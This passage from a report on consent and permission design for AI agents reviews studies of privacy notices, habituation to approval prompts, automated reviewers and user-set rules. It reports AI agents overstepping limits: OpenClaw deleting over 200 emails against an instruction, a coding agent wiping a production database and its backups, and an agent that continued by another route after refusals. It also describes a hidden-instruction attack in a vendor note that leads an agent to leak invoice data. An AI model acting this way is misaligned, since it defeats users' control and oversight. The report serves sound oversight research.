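This is more encouraging for consent than the NameDrop result, because it suggests people can have a decent general idea of an arrangement without reading the notice. It's less reassuring for agents, where differences between arrangements matter more. A program that can read a calendar may present nearly the same screen as one that can also delete appointments.

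People also seem to understand permission to read their data better than permission to post on their behalf. Robinson and Bonneau (2014), in *Cognitive Disconnect*, found that Facebook users generally knew what data a connected site could read from their profiles but not the full extent of what it could post there. Their expectations about posting depended on which site requested access, although Facebook's limits were the same for every site. Users understood detailed, specific messages better than broad ones, which is a reason not to make every notice as short as possible.

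People may also forget which apps they have authorized. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 432 Google users, 52% of whom remembered authorizing at least one third-party app. Of the 214 who returned for a second survey that examined their actual accounts, 67% had one. The two groups aren't identical, so the gap is only a rough measure of forgetting. Participants also worried more about apps seeing personal details such as their email address than about access to their calendars, emails or stored files, which could expose far more. The researchers suggest that people extend their trust in Google to the apps that connect to it. If travellers do the same, they may judge the travel program's calendar request by the reputation of the company that runs the calendar, which has no control over what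 the program does with the entries it copies.

### The EU's attempt to replace cookie banners

Another approach is to ask people once and make every website respect their answer. The European Commission proposed this for cookies on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposed Article 88b, people could have set their choice in one place, such as the browser, which would have automatically signalled it to each site. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), websites would have had to respect the signal, and large browser makers would have had four years to provide it.

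PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, dropped the signal from its text on 18 June 2026 after intense lobbying in which Google played a central role. Google had argued that Article 88b would tie the law to a "proven-failed architecture", as quoted in Heer's *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (2026). The privacy group noyb blames misleading design for most of the frustration with banners and criticized the Council's decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) had also supported the signal. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reported that nineteen digital-rights groups asked lawmakers in September to keep it.

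History gives Google's objection some support. Browsers once supported P3P, a standard for machine-readable privacy policies, but McDonald and Cranor noted that most users never became familiar with it. Do Not Track, a later browser signal, also failed. But websites in most places could legally ignore Do Not Track, and the Commission wanted to add a legal duty to respect a user's signal. A better objection is that this duty might have had a large exception for publishers and media companies. When Heer looked at the proposal in November 2025, it seemed that they could ignore the signal and ask users anyway.

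On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed on a negotiating position that does not include the signal. The position keeps the existing consent rule but adds exceptions, including ones for anonymous visitor statistics and security. Users could refuse with one click, and a site would then have to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose, rather than the six the Commission had proposed. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, which voted against the position along with Austria and Estonia, thought three months was enough.

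None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and could still try to restore the signal in the negotiations that follow. Even after a deal, the Council's text would give member states 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law, according to KIberblick. As of early December 2026, Europeans still have banners, and the Council, which must agree on any replacement with Parliament, has voted to keep them.

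With a browser signal, the traveller could have told the hotel's website not to track them, but the signal would not have affected which subcontractors receive their name and travel dates.

### The case for notices nobody reads

Notices can benefit customers even if nobody reads them, partly because they bind the company. McDonald and Cranor explain that American companies were not strictly required to post a privacy policy, but once they did, the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as deception.

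This can reach at least one step down a chain of companies. Cartmanager supplied shopping-cart software to online shops that had promised not to sell their customers' data, then secretly rented out the customer lists. Cartmanager had no privacy policy of its own to violate, but the FTC acted against it on the theory that breaking its clients' promises was unfair. By the same reasoning, a hotel's published promise might protect a traveller against a booking-software supplier they have never heard of.

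Notices also give outsiders something to check. In 1998 a report for the FTC found that 92% of American commercial websites collected data but only 14% gave comprehensive notice of what they did with it. In August 2023 the technology site Stack Diary reported that the terms of Zoom, the video-call company, appeared to let it train AI on customers' content. After a public outcry, Zoom changed the terms within days, even though most of its customers had presumably never read them.

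Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to software sellers' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read very little of it. Some economists have hoped that companies would offer everyone decent terms in order to keep a careful minority of customers, but that minority seems too small.

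The protection depends on what the company promises, and companies have an incentive to make vague promises. If the travel program's policy includes the phrase "may share data with partners", the program can share the traveller's details with all 30 subcontractors without violating the policy. A regulator could demand details that are easier to check, such as a public list of recipients, the data each one gets and any commission the program earns. Hardly any travellers would read the list, but a journalist could compare it with what the program sends.

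## Approval prompts and habituation

A permission prompt avoids several of the problems with privacy policies. It is a few lines long and concerns one action, and the agent waits for an answer before acting. If the travel program asked "Buy this non-refundable ticket for $460?", the traveller would learn the cancellation terms while they could still choose a different fare. But an agent that asks before every action produces many prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), prompts in its coding agent can require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. People respond less and less to things they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation, so users may have stopped reading the prompts by the time an important one appears.

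### How researchers measured habituation

Habituation is less deliberate than skipping a privacy policy, which people usually decide to do. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it and unconsciously compare later warnings with it. If a new warning looks similar enough, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the warning itself. This is a problem for prompts with a fixed layout and changing text, because the text is what users need to read. In an online experiment the paper cites, the message in a dialog box changed after people had seen it many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

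*Android Permissions* (2012) is an early study of permission prompts on Android phones, which at the time listed an app's permissions just before installation and let the user either accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues asked 25 people to install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning that the study was about security. Of the 24 who had previously installed apps themselves, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did.

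Habituation can't be the whole explanation, because some users had never noticed the list. Many people also misunderstood what they read. In an online survey of 308 Android users, Felt and colleagues found that only 3% answered all three comprehension questions correctly. One permission allowed an app to place phone calls, but its large heading was "Services that cost you money". Nearly as many people thought it allowed credit-card purchases as answered correctly.

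Later researchers looked for habituation in the brain. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, and found that activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues found that the pattern held over a working week, which suggests that single-session experiments had not misrepresented habituation.

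*Tuning Out Security Warnings* describes one such five-day experiment. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a scanner, rating the severity of 40 warnings that each appeared four times a day. An eye tracker recorded how many points on each image they looked at, and the average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the last. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

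Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 university students, because people in a scanner aren't making real decisions. Each weekday, the students downloaded and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. The researchers told them not to install any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on this rule. At first they rejected 87% of such apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

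The students saw only about five warnings a day, and at the end they still said they were very concerned about the four permissions. Some of them may have noticed that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. But both groups had the chance to learn that, so the 21-point gap between them is probably due to attention.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

Despite these results, security warnings can be effective. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) collected data on more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing in May and June 2013. Users heeded the large majority of warnings about malicious software and about phishing sites, which trick visitors into giving away information such as passwords. Depending on the browser, they clicked through 7% or 23% of the malicious software warnings and 9% or 18% of the phishing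 warnings.

They were less obedient when the browser showed an SSL warning, which means it couldn't verify a website's identity. Firefox users continued past 33% of these warnings and Chrome users past 70%. Akhawe and Felt suggest several reasons for the gap. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, whereas Chrome repeated its warning on every visit, so Chrome users may have seen more warnings and paid less attention to each. Firefox's warning looked more alarming and included a picture of a policeman. Chrome also blocked users from continuing to some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out some of the cases where people would have been most careful.

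Nearly every malware or phishing warning was correct, but many SSL warnings came from harmless mistakes in a website's setup. Someone who had clicked past ten SSL warnings without trouble had correctly learned that they were often false alarms.

Permission prompts for agents are more like the SSL warnings, because they are frequent and mostly concern harmless actions. Refusing an agent's request is also more disruptive than heeding a browser warning, since it may hold up the job the user wanted done, while someone who heeds a warning loses one web page and can often find another.

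### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic's August 2026 article describes a more direct test of how people handle an agent's prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without running anything dangerous.

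The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed, so if both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits the older research on habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized where in the session the command appeared. If the vendor did not, the testers who had already been through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

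But fatigue during the session can't be the main problem, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some probably brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

The last possibility is a serious limitation. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said that the setting had influenced them to click through. Developers working on their own projects would presumably look more carefully because their own files are at risk, so 13.6% is probably too low for them. But even if they caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half of what the reviewer caught.

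Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The choice of commands may have favoured the reviewer, because Anthropic built it to recognise destructive commands and these were clearly destructive. People might do relatively better when a command is dangerous only because of something they know, such as which of two folders contains the only copy of their photos.

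In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

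Anthropic examined sessions on real projects from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence avoids the problem of the artificial setting, but a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

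This does not mean that an automated reviewer is better than a careful human. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a regression for anyone who carefully approves every action. The August experiment suggests that few people review actions this carefully.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click reflexively. But the rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are for safe commands, which users are right to approve.

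Suppose that one command in 200 is dangerous. This number is invented, but the argument works for any small fraction. Of 10,000 prompts, 50 would be for dangerous commands. A user who never made a mistake would reject those and approve the other 99.5%, which is more than real users approve. The table compares this user with three others.

| Hypothetical user | Dangerous commands refused, out of 50 | Safe commands refused, out of 9,950 | Share of all prompts approved |
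|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Catches every danger but is overcautious | 50 | 250 | 97% |
| Catches 13.6% of dangers, like the testers | 7 | 293 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The two users in the middle have the same approval rate, but one stops every dangerous command and the other stops about one in seven. Telling them apart requires planting a dangerous command and seeing whether they stop it, so the experiment matters more than the usage data.

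The base rate also helps explain how the habit forms. A user who approves everything makes the right decision 199 times out of 200 and finishes sooner. They could go through several sessions before anything goes wrong, and by then they may have stopped checking the prompts. If the dangerous command is equally likely to come anywhere in a run of 200 prompts, it will come after the first 50 three times out of four. At the testers' detection rates of 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the rest, a user would catch it about 8% of the time.

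Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions, so they are evidently willing to say no when a request seems worth their attention. But a user can reject a plan because they want a different approach, without having noticed any danger. Anthropic's experiment didn't plant dangerous steps in plans, so it can't show how many such steps users would catch.

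Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic says that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had set a rule letting some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Citing earlier Anthropic data, the technology news site The Decoder reported that even new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and that people gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience.

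*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Users in these cases had often turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. A product that prompts users too often may therefore get less human review than one that prompts them rarely.

### Why developers say they approve

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners, conducted between June and August 2026, about how they handle permission requests from agents. The researchers then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

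The interviewees gave several reasons. One complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. A third had three hours to deliver some work and decided not to read anything. Some were relaxed because the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do little damage, which seems a better reason than the others.

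Most people check some requests more closely than others, though. In the survey, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same about unexpected requests. Nearly everyone was more willing to grant read-only access. Checking selectively is sensible if dangerous requests look dangerous, but often they don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run setup.py, which looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports, 31 involved uninformative prompts, which showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

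Read-only access can also do more harm than its name suggests when an agent can pass on what it reads. A travel program with read-only access to a calendar could reveal a doctor's appointment to an insurer, even though it can't delete the appointment.

Salerno and colleagues' survey relies on self-reports from volunteers, many of them from professional networks and online forums, who may take more interest in permissions than most developers do. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of testers who caught a dangerous command. The two groups are different, but some survey respondents probably overestimate how careful they are.

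One of the paper's recommendations is that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve because they are tired or in a hurry. If a traveller clicks "allow" on twenty requests to share their phone number, the travel program shouldn't infer that they are happy to share it with everyone.

### Fewer prompts and clearer ones

An obvious remedy is to show fewer prompts. If software stopped prompting for 180 of the 199 safe commands in the earlier example, the user would see 20 prompts instead of 200, and one of the 20 would be for a dangerous command. The prompts would then be somewhat more like the browser warnings about malware, which were uncommon and almost always right. Vance and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the share of people who immediately noticed a change in a dialog fell by two-thirds when the dialog was shown more often.

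But reducing the number of prompts in a session may not be enough. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even before the prompts had piled up. People might become more attentive after months of seeing few prompts, but this experiment could not test that. Something also has to decide which 180 commands are safe enough to run without asking, and if it wrongly lets a command run, the user never gets a chance to object.

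Changing the appearance of prompts has better experimental support, since it kept the students' rejection rate at 76% instead of 55%. But even those students became less careful over three weeks, though they saw only five warnings a day. It isn't clear that a new colour or animation would still attract attention after a hundred prompts in an afternoon. Changing the appearance also doesn't help someone who reads a command carefully but doesn't understand it.

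Approval prompts need better content. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. A standard prompt gives the user no reason to refuse, because it shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name but not the earlier copying.

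In one study, 80 volunteers each saw one of four types of prompt and responded to 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The fourth version contained the same facts as the log but combined them into a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. People who saw this version approved 24% of the unsafe requests.

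Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people more information. The summary may have helped a little more than the plain log, but the difference was small and could be due to chance. Both kinds of prompt also took more effort. The median decision took 33 seconds with the summary and 16 with a conventional prompt, so 200 prompts would take nearly two hours rather than 54 minutes. People also refused 14% of safe requests with the summary, compared with 8% with the conventional prompt.

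Hossain and colleagues did not test habituation, and their participants had good reason to stay alert because every second request was unsafe. Someone who sees one dangerous request in 200 might soon skip the summary too. Detailed prompts probably work best when they are rare, so designers have to decide where to use them.

### Asking about plans and irreversible steps

An agent could ask for approval at the points where a check would save the most work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip. Seven disliked checking the result only at the end, because an early mistake could spoil everything that followed. But one participant said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

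Zhou and colleagues then built a model that schedules interruptions to the user to minimize total expected time. Each check takes time, but waiting longer between checks means more work to redo if something has gone wrong. In an experiment with 48 people, this approach reduced completion time by about 14% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

However, saving time isn't quite the right goal for authorization, because the model depends on the user being able to correct a mistake and have the agent redo the steps. That works for a bad hotel search but not for a non-refundable ticket. A check just after the purchase is useless, even if the timing is convenient. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for those that can't. Deleting a file with a backup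 would then need less attention than deleting the only copy.

The travel program should therefore search freely and stop once, before it spends any money. It could then offer the earlier choice between a non-refundable flight with insurance and a refundable flight without it. The traveller can answer this question with a sentence or two of explanation, because it is about the trip rather than about software. Their answer also settles the choice left open when they first gave permission. Judging by Anthropic's figures on plans, people are much more likely to push back on a question like this than on a request to run one command.

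Even after the traveller approves the plan, the fare might sell out, and the program would have to find another flight. Somebody then has to decide whether the replacement is close enough to what the traveller approved, and an assistant that has already handed over the job may not be notified of the change. Irreversible steps are also more common than they appear. The traveller can't take back their date of birth once a company has it, and the six services and their subcontractors make 36 possible recipients. A prompt before each disclosure would bring back the habituation that fewer prompts were meant to prevent.

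It can also be unclear what a refusal covers. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Similarly, a traveller who won't let an agent send a passport scan to one hotel may object to that hotel or to sending passport scans at all. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users say which they mean. The broader refusal amounts to a rule for later actions, although Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who could set such rules mostly chose to keep being asked.

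## Rules the user sets in advance

Standing rules let the user decide in advance whether an agent may take a kind of action without asking, must ask first, or may never take it. The traveller might let the travel program search freely, make it ask before buying anything non-refundable, and forbid it to spend more than $1,200. The spending limit would prevent a tired user from approving a $1,500 package by clicking too fast. Standing rules only work if software enforces them and people choose rules that settle whether some actions are allowed.

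### Why telling the agent isn't enough

The easiest way to state a rule is to type it into the chat. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, did this with OpenClaw, an autonomous agent she was testing on her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox, but once she connected it to her larger, real one, it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post (quoted in Fortune, 2026), so she ran to the computer that hosted the agent.

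In *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent*, Barrientos blames context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it. This would explain why the trouble started with the bigger inbox. But the more basic problem is that the instruction existed only as text for the model to read, and nothing checked the agent's calls to the email deletion tool against it. Li and colleagues mention a similar case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although the agent's instructions prohibited destructive operations.

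An instruction in the chat influences which action the model chooses, while an enforced rule can block the action after the model has chosen it. Even if OpenClaw had lost Yue's instruction and tried to delete all 200 emails, an enforced rule against deletion would have blocked every attempt made through the tools it covered.

### From a sentence to a checkpoint

A user's rule becomes an enforced limit in three steps. The user states the rule in a sentence, software translates it into limits on particular tools and inputs, and a checkpoint between the agent and its tools checks each call against the rule before letting it through.

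Take the rule "spend at most $1,200 on this trip". To translate it, the software has to identify every tool that can spend money, such as the airline's booking tool and the insurer's purchase tool. For each one, it has to find the input that contains the price. It also needs a running total, because the cap applies to the whole trip. If the program then tries to buy the refundable flight, the hotel and the insurance, the checkpoint works like this:

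| Attempted purchase | Price | Total if it goes ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable flight | $640 | $640 | Allowed |
| Hotel, two nights | $540 | $1,180 | Allowed |
| Insurance | $60 | $1,240 | Blocked |

None of these purchases comes close to $1,200, so a checkpoint that looked at each price separately would allow all three. If the program had bought the insurance before the hotel, the checkpoint on total spending would have blocked the hotel, leaving the traveller with an insured flight but no hotel. The cap prevents overspending, but the program still has to price the whole trip before it buys anything.

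Whoever translates the traveller's sentence also has to settle questions it left open, such as whether a refundable deposit counts towards the total and whether cancelling a booking frees up the money again. The checkpoint can't count fees that the traveller pays at the hotel desk, because those payments never pass through a tool.

Few travellers could write such a rule in code, so some systems use a language model to translate it. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can ask in plain language to give the agent access to their calendar for July. The system converts the request into a formal permission, which the user can check for mistakes and edit before it takes effect. However, two permissions can overlap, so removing one may not end the access it gave, and *AC4A* leaves users to resolve these overlaps themselves.

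Even an accurately translated cap has no effect if only the traveller's assistant checks it, because the assistant hands over the job before any purchase. The travel program or the payment processor has to apply the cap too.

### Reusing an approval within limits

Users can also set rules by answering permission prompts. Many products offer an "always allow" button, which creates a standing rule for a whole tool, whatever inputs the agent gives it. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent search files because it needs prices from a sales folder. The same permission later lets the agent search the entire home directory. In their user study, 13 of the 16 people said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

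Li and colleagues built Conleash, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and limits what each approval covers. It describes every call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (for example, read, write or delete). An earlier approval covers a new call only if the call falls within that approval on all four properties. For instance, a file falls within its folder, which falls within the local disk, and permission to read falls within permission to read and write.

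Suppose the traveller keeps booking documents in one folder, and the agent asks to read the hotel confirmation there. Conleash would let the traveller approve that file alone or the whole folder. If they choose the folder, the agent can read the flight confirmation without asking. It would have to ask again before reading a tax return in another folder, or before sending either confirmation to an insurer or deleting it.

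When several rules cover the same call, Conleash follows the most specific ones. If those conflict, it asks the user. Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval can override. None of the four properties is an amount of money, so a spending cap would need an additional check.

Conleash still uses language models. A model drafts the formal version of each prohibition, and a separate request to the model produces test cases, such as a call that the prohibition should block. If the draft fails a test, the model must redraft it. A model also describes each call in terms of the four properties, which takes nearly five seconds. A program with fixed logic then makes the decision in about eight milliseconds. The program always makes the same decision for the same description, but the model's description can be wrong.

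In the user study, the 16 participants wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, and Conleash enforced 45 of them correctly. The failures came from vague wording such as "don't touch my photos". Conleash also cannot express some rules that are clear to a person, such as an approval that lasts only for today. Long chains are also harder. On partly synthetic tasks that broke a prohibition, Conleash blocked 86% of those that used tools from one server but 74% of those that used tools from several.

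Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Conleash caught 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval, while ordinary "always allow" rules caught none and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. The comparison favors Conleash, because Conleash's own four properties defined what counted as going beyond an approval. Auto mode, by contrast, checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves.

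Participants chose "always allow" for 46% of their decisions when the permission had boundaries, compared with 13% when it covered a whole tool. People seem more willing to settle a question in advance when the rule is narrow. But the 16 participants were recruited from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of them used AI agents every day.

### What ordinary users did with rules

Yan's experiment from August 2026 tested standing rules on people who don't work in software. The 113 participants, all U.S. residents, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and trip preparations. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, the day's tasks required 11, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages.

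One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. A second group of 44 had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

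The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, 39.6%, compared with 59.6% for those who were asked to approve each action and 53.9% for those with the automated reviewer. The reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participants for a final decision, so the 53.9% reflects their choices rather than the reviewer's ability to block. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers were 20 percentage points behind the people who approved each action, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. They were 14.5 points behind the automated-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

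The rules had little effect because most of them deferred the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 35 participants, 16 chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. "Never" rules blocked 31 of the remaining actions, and "allow" rules let the other 15 run automatically.

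The table shows how often participants in each group approved an overreach action when they saw a prompt for it.

| Overreach action | Approved every action themselves | Had an automated reviewer | Wrote rules and chose "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
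| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The rule-writers approved each of these actions more often than the other groups did. This may be partly because the last column leaves out the most cautious people. Ten participants, for example, chose "never" for private information, so they saw no prompts about private messages. But this can't explain the group's weaker protection overall, since the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

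Perhaps people who have just written rules feel already protected, and so relax when a prompt appears. The experiment can't confirm this, although participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. Participants' judgments of example actions before the simulated day began were also a poor guide to what they did later. In 56 cases, a rule-writer got a prompt for something they had said the assistant should never do, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

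Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. But writing them took time, and the total was 129 seconds compared with 142 for people who approved everything, a difference too small to be reliable. Over weeks of use, the time saved would probably grow, because the user writes the rules only once. The number of "ask" prompts would probably grow too, and with it the risk of habituation.

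### Was "ask" a mistake?

In three of the four categories, the alternatives to "ask" weren't very good, even though the results make "ask" look like a bad choice. Based on Yan's counts, the ten "never" rules on private information blocked 20 overreach actions and no required ones, because none of the day's tasks required private information. The six on spending, sending and deleting blocked 11 overreach actions but also 11 required ones. For example, banning all spending blocked the required ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass.

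Participants seem to have noticed that the categories were too broad. Beforehand, they had judged two examples from each category. When they gave different answers to the two, they usually chose "ask" for the category (53 of 66 cases). In the 22 cases where they said "allow" to both or "never" to both, they set a matching rule only half the time. Keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible because they didn't know what would come up that day.

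The study had only 35 rule-writers, and 19 of them joined after Yan had stopped assigning people to groups at random and was recruiting only rule-writers. Among people who joined earlier, the gap between rule-writers and those who approved everything was even larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of those people were rule-writers. The simulation also used no real money or messages, and people might be more careful with their own.

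Another problem is that Yan, not the participants, decided which actions were overreach. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance, in which case approving it was not a failure of protection. But this doesn't explain the difference between the groups, since Yan used the same labels for all of them. Even without the airport call, the share of overreach that the rule-writers blocked was over 20 percentage points lower than the share blocked by the people asked to approve every action.

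### When software sorts a tool wrongly

Yan's participants didn't have to worry about translation errors, because Yan had assigned each action to a category by hand. A real product would need software to do this for thousands of tools. Yan built such a program, which uses a language model to infer what kinds of action a tool can perform from its name, description and list of inputs.

On 100 tools the program had not seen before, it agreed with human labellers about the main kind of action 90% of the time and about the full set of actions 69% of the time. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and it stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but increased unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Referral couldn't reduce the misses further because the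 program was confident about most of its mistakes.

These figures may overstate the errors for everyday tools, because Yan deliberately included ambiguous ones. But nobody in the test was trying to deceive the program, so errors may be more common when sellers want to avoid spending rules. A seller could, for example, describe a payment tool as one that "confirms your reservation". At a 14% error rate, if a travel program had seven tools that can spend money, a ban on spending would miss about one of them.

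The program also labels tools rather than individual calls, so a payment tool gets the same label whether it charges $5 or $5,000. A payment card with a $1,200 limit would be a safer way to cap the travel program's spending, because the card issuer can decline a charge without knowing the tool's name.

### Rules that fit one case and not the next

Even a perfectly translated rule can be wrong for a situation the user didn't foresee. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing ways to involve users in an agent's permissions. In tests of six designs across three scenarios with simulated users, no design was best in every scenario. One design turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan cites that design's results as evidence that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

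In an example from Brigham and colleagues, someone emails an agent and asks it to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell which. If the user approves a cousin's request and the software turns that approval into a rule for everyone who asks about the reunion, a stranger who asks will get the details too. It is easy to imagine a user accepting such a rule by mistake, but the evaluation used simulated users, so it can't show how often real people would.

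The software practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' interviews and survey also judged the same permission differently depending on its scope, the task and the environment. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, criticizes designs that assume one decision holds for all future circumstances. In the trip example, the traveller might let the program give an insurer their date of birth to buy a policy. If the software saves this as "share date of birth with insurers", the program could send the date of birth to a dozen insurers next month just to compare prices.

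### What a rule can settle

A rule can replace an approval prompt if software can check whether a tool call breaks the rule and the user would answer the prompt the same way every time. A cap on total spending meets both conditions once someone has decided how to count deposits and refunds. A ban on public posts also meets them for users who would never want a travel program to post anything.

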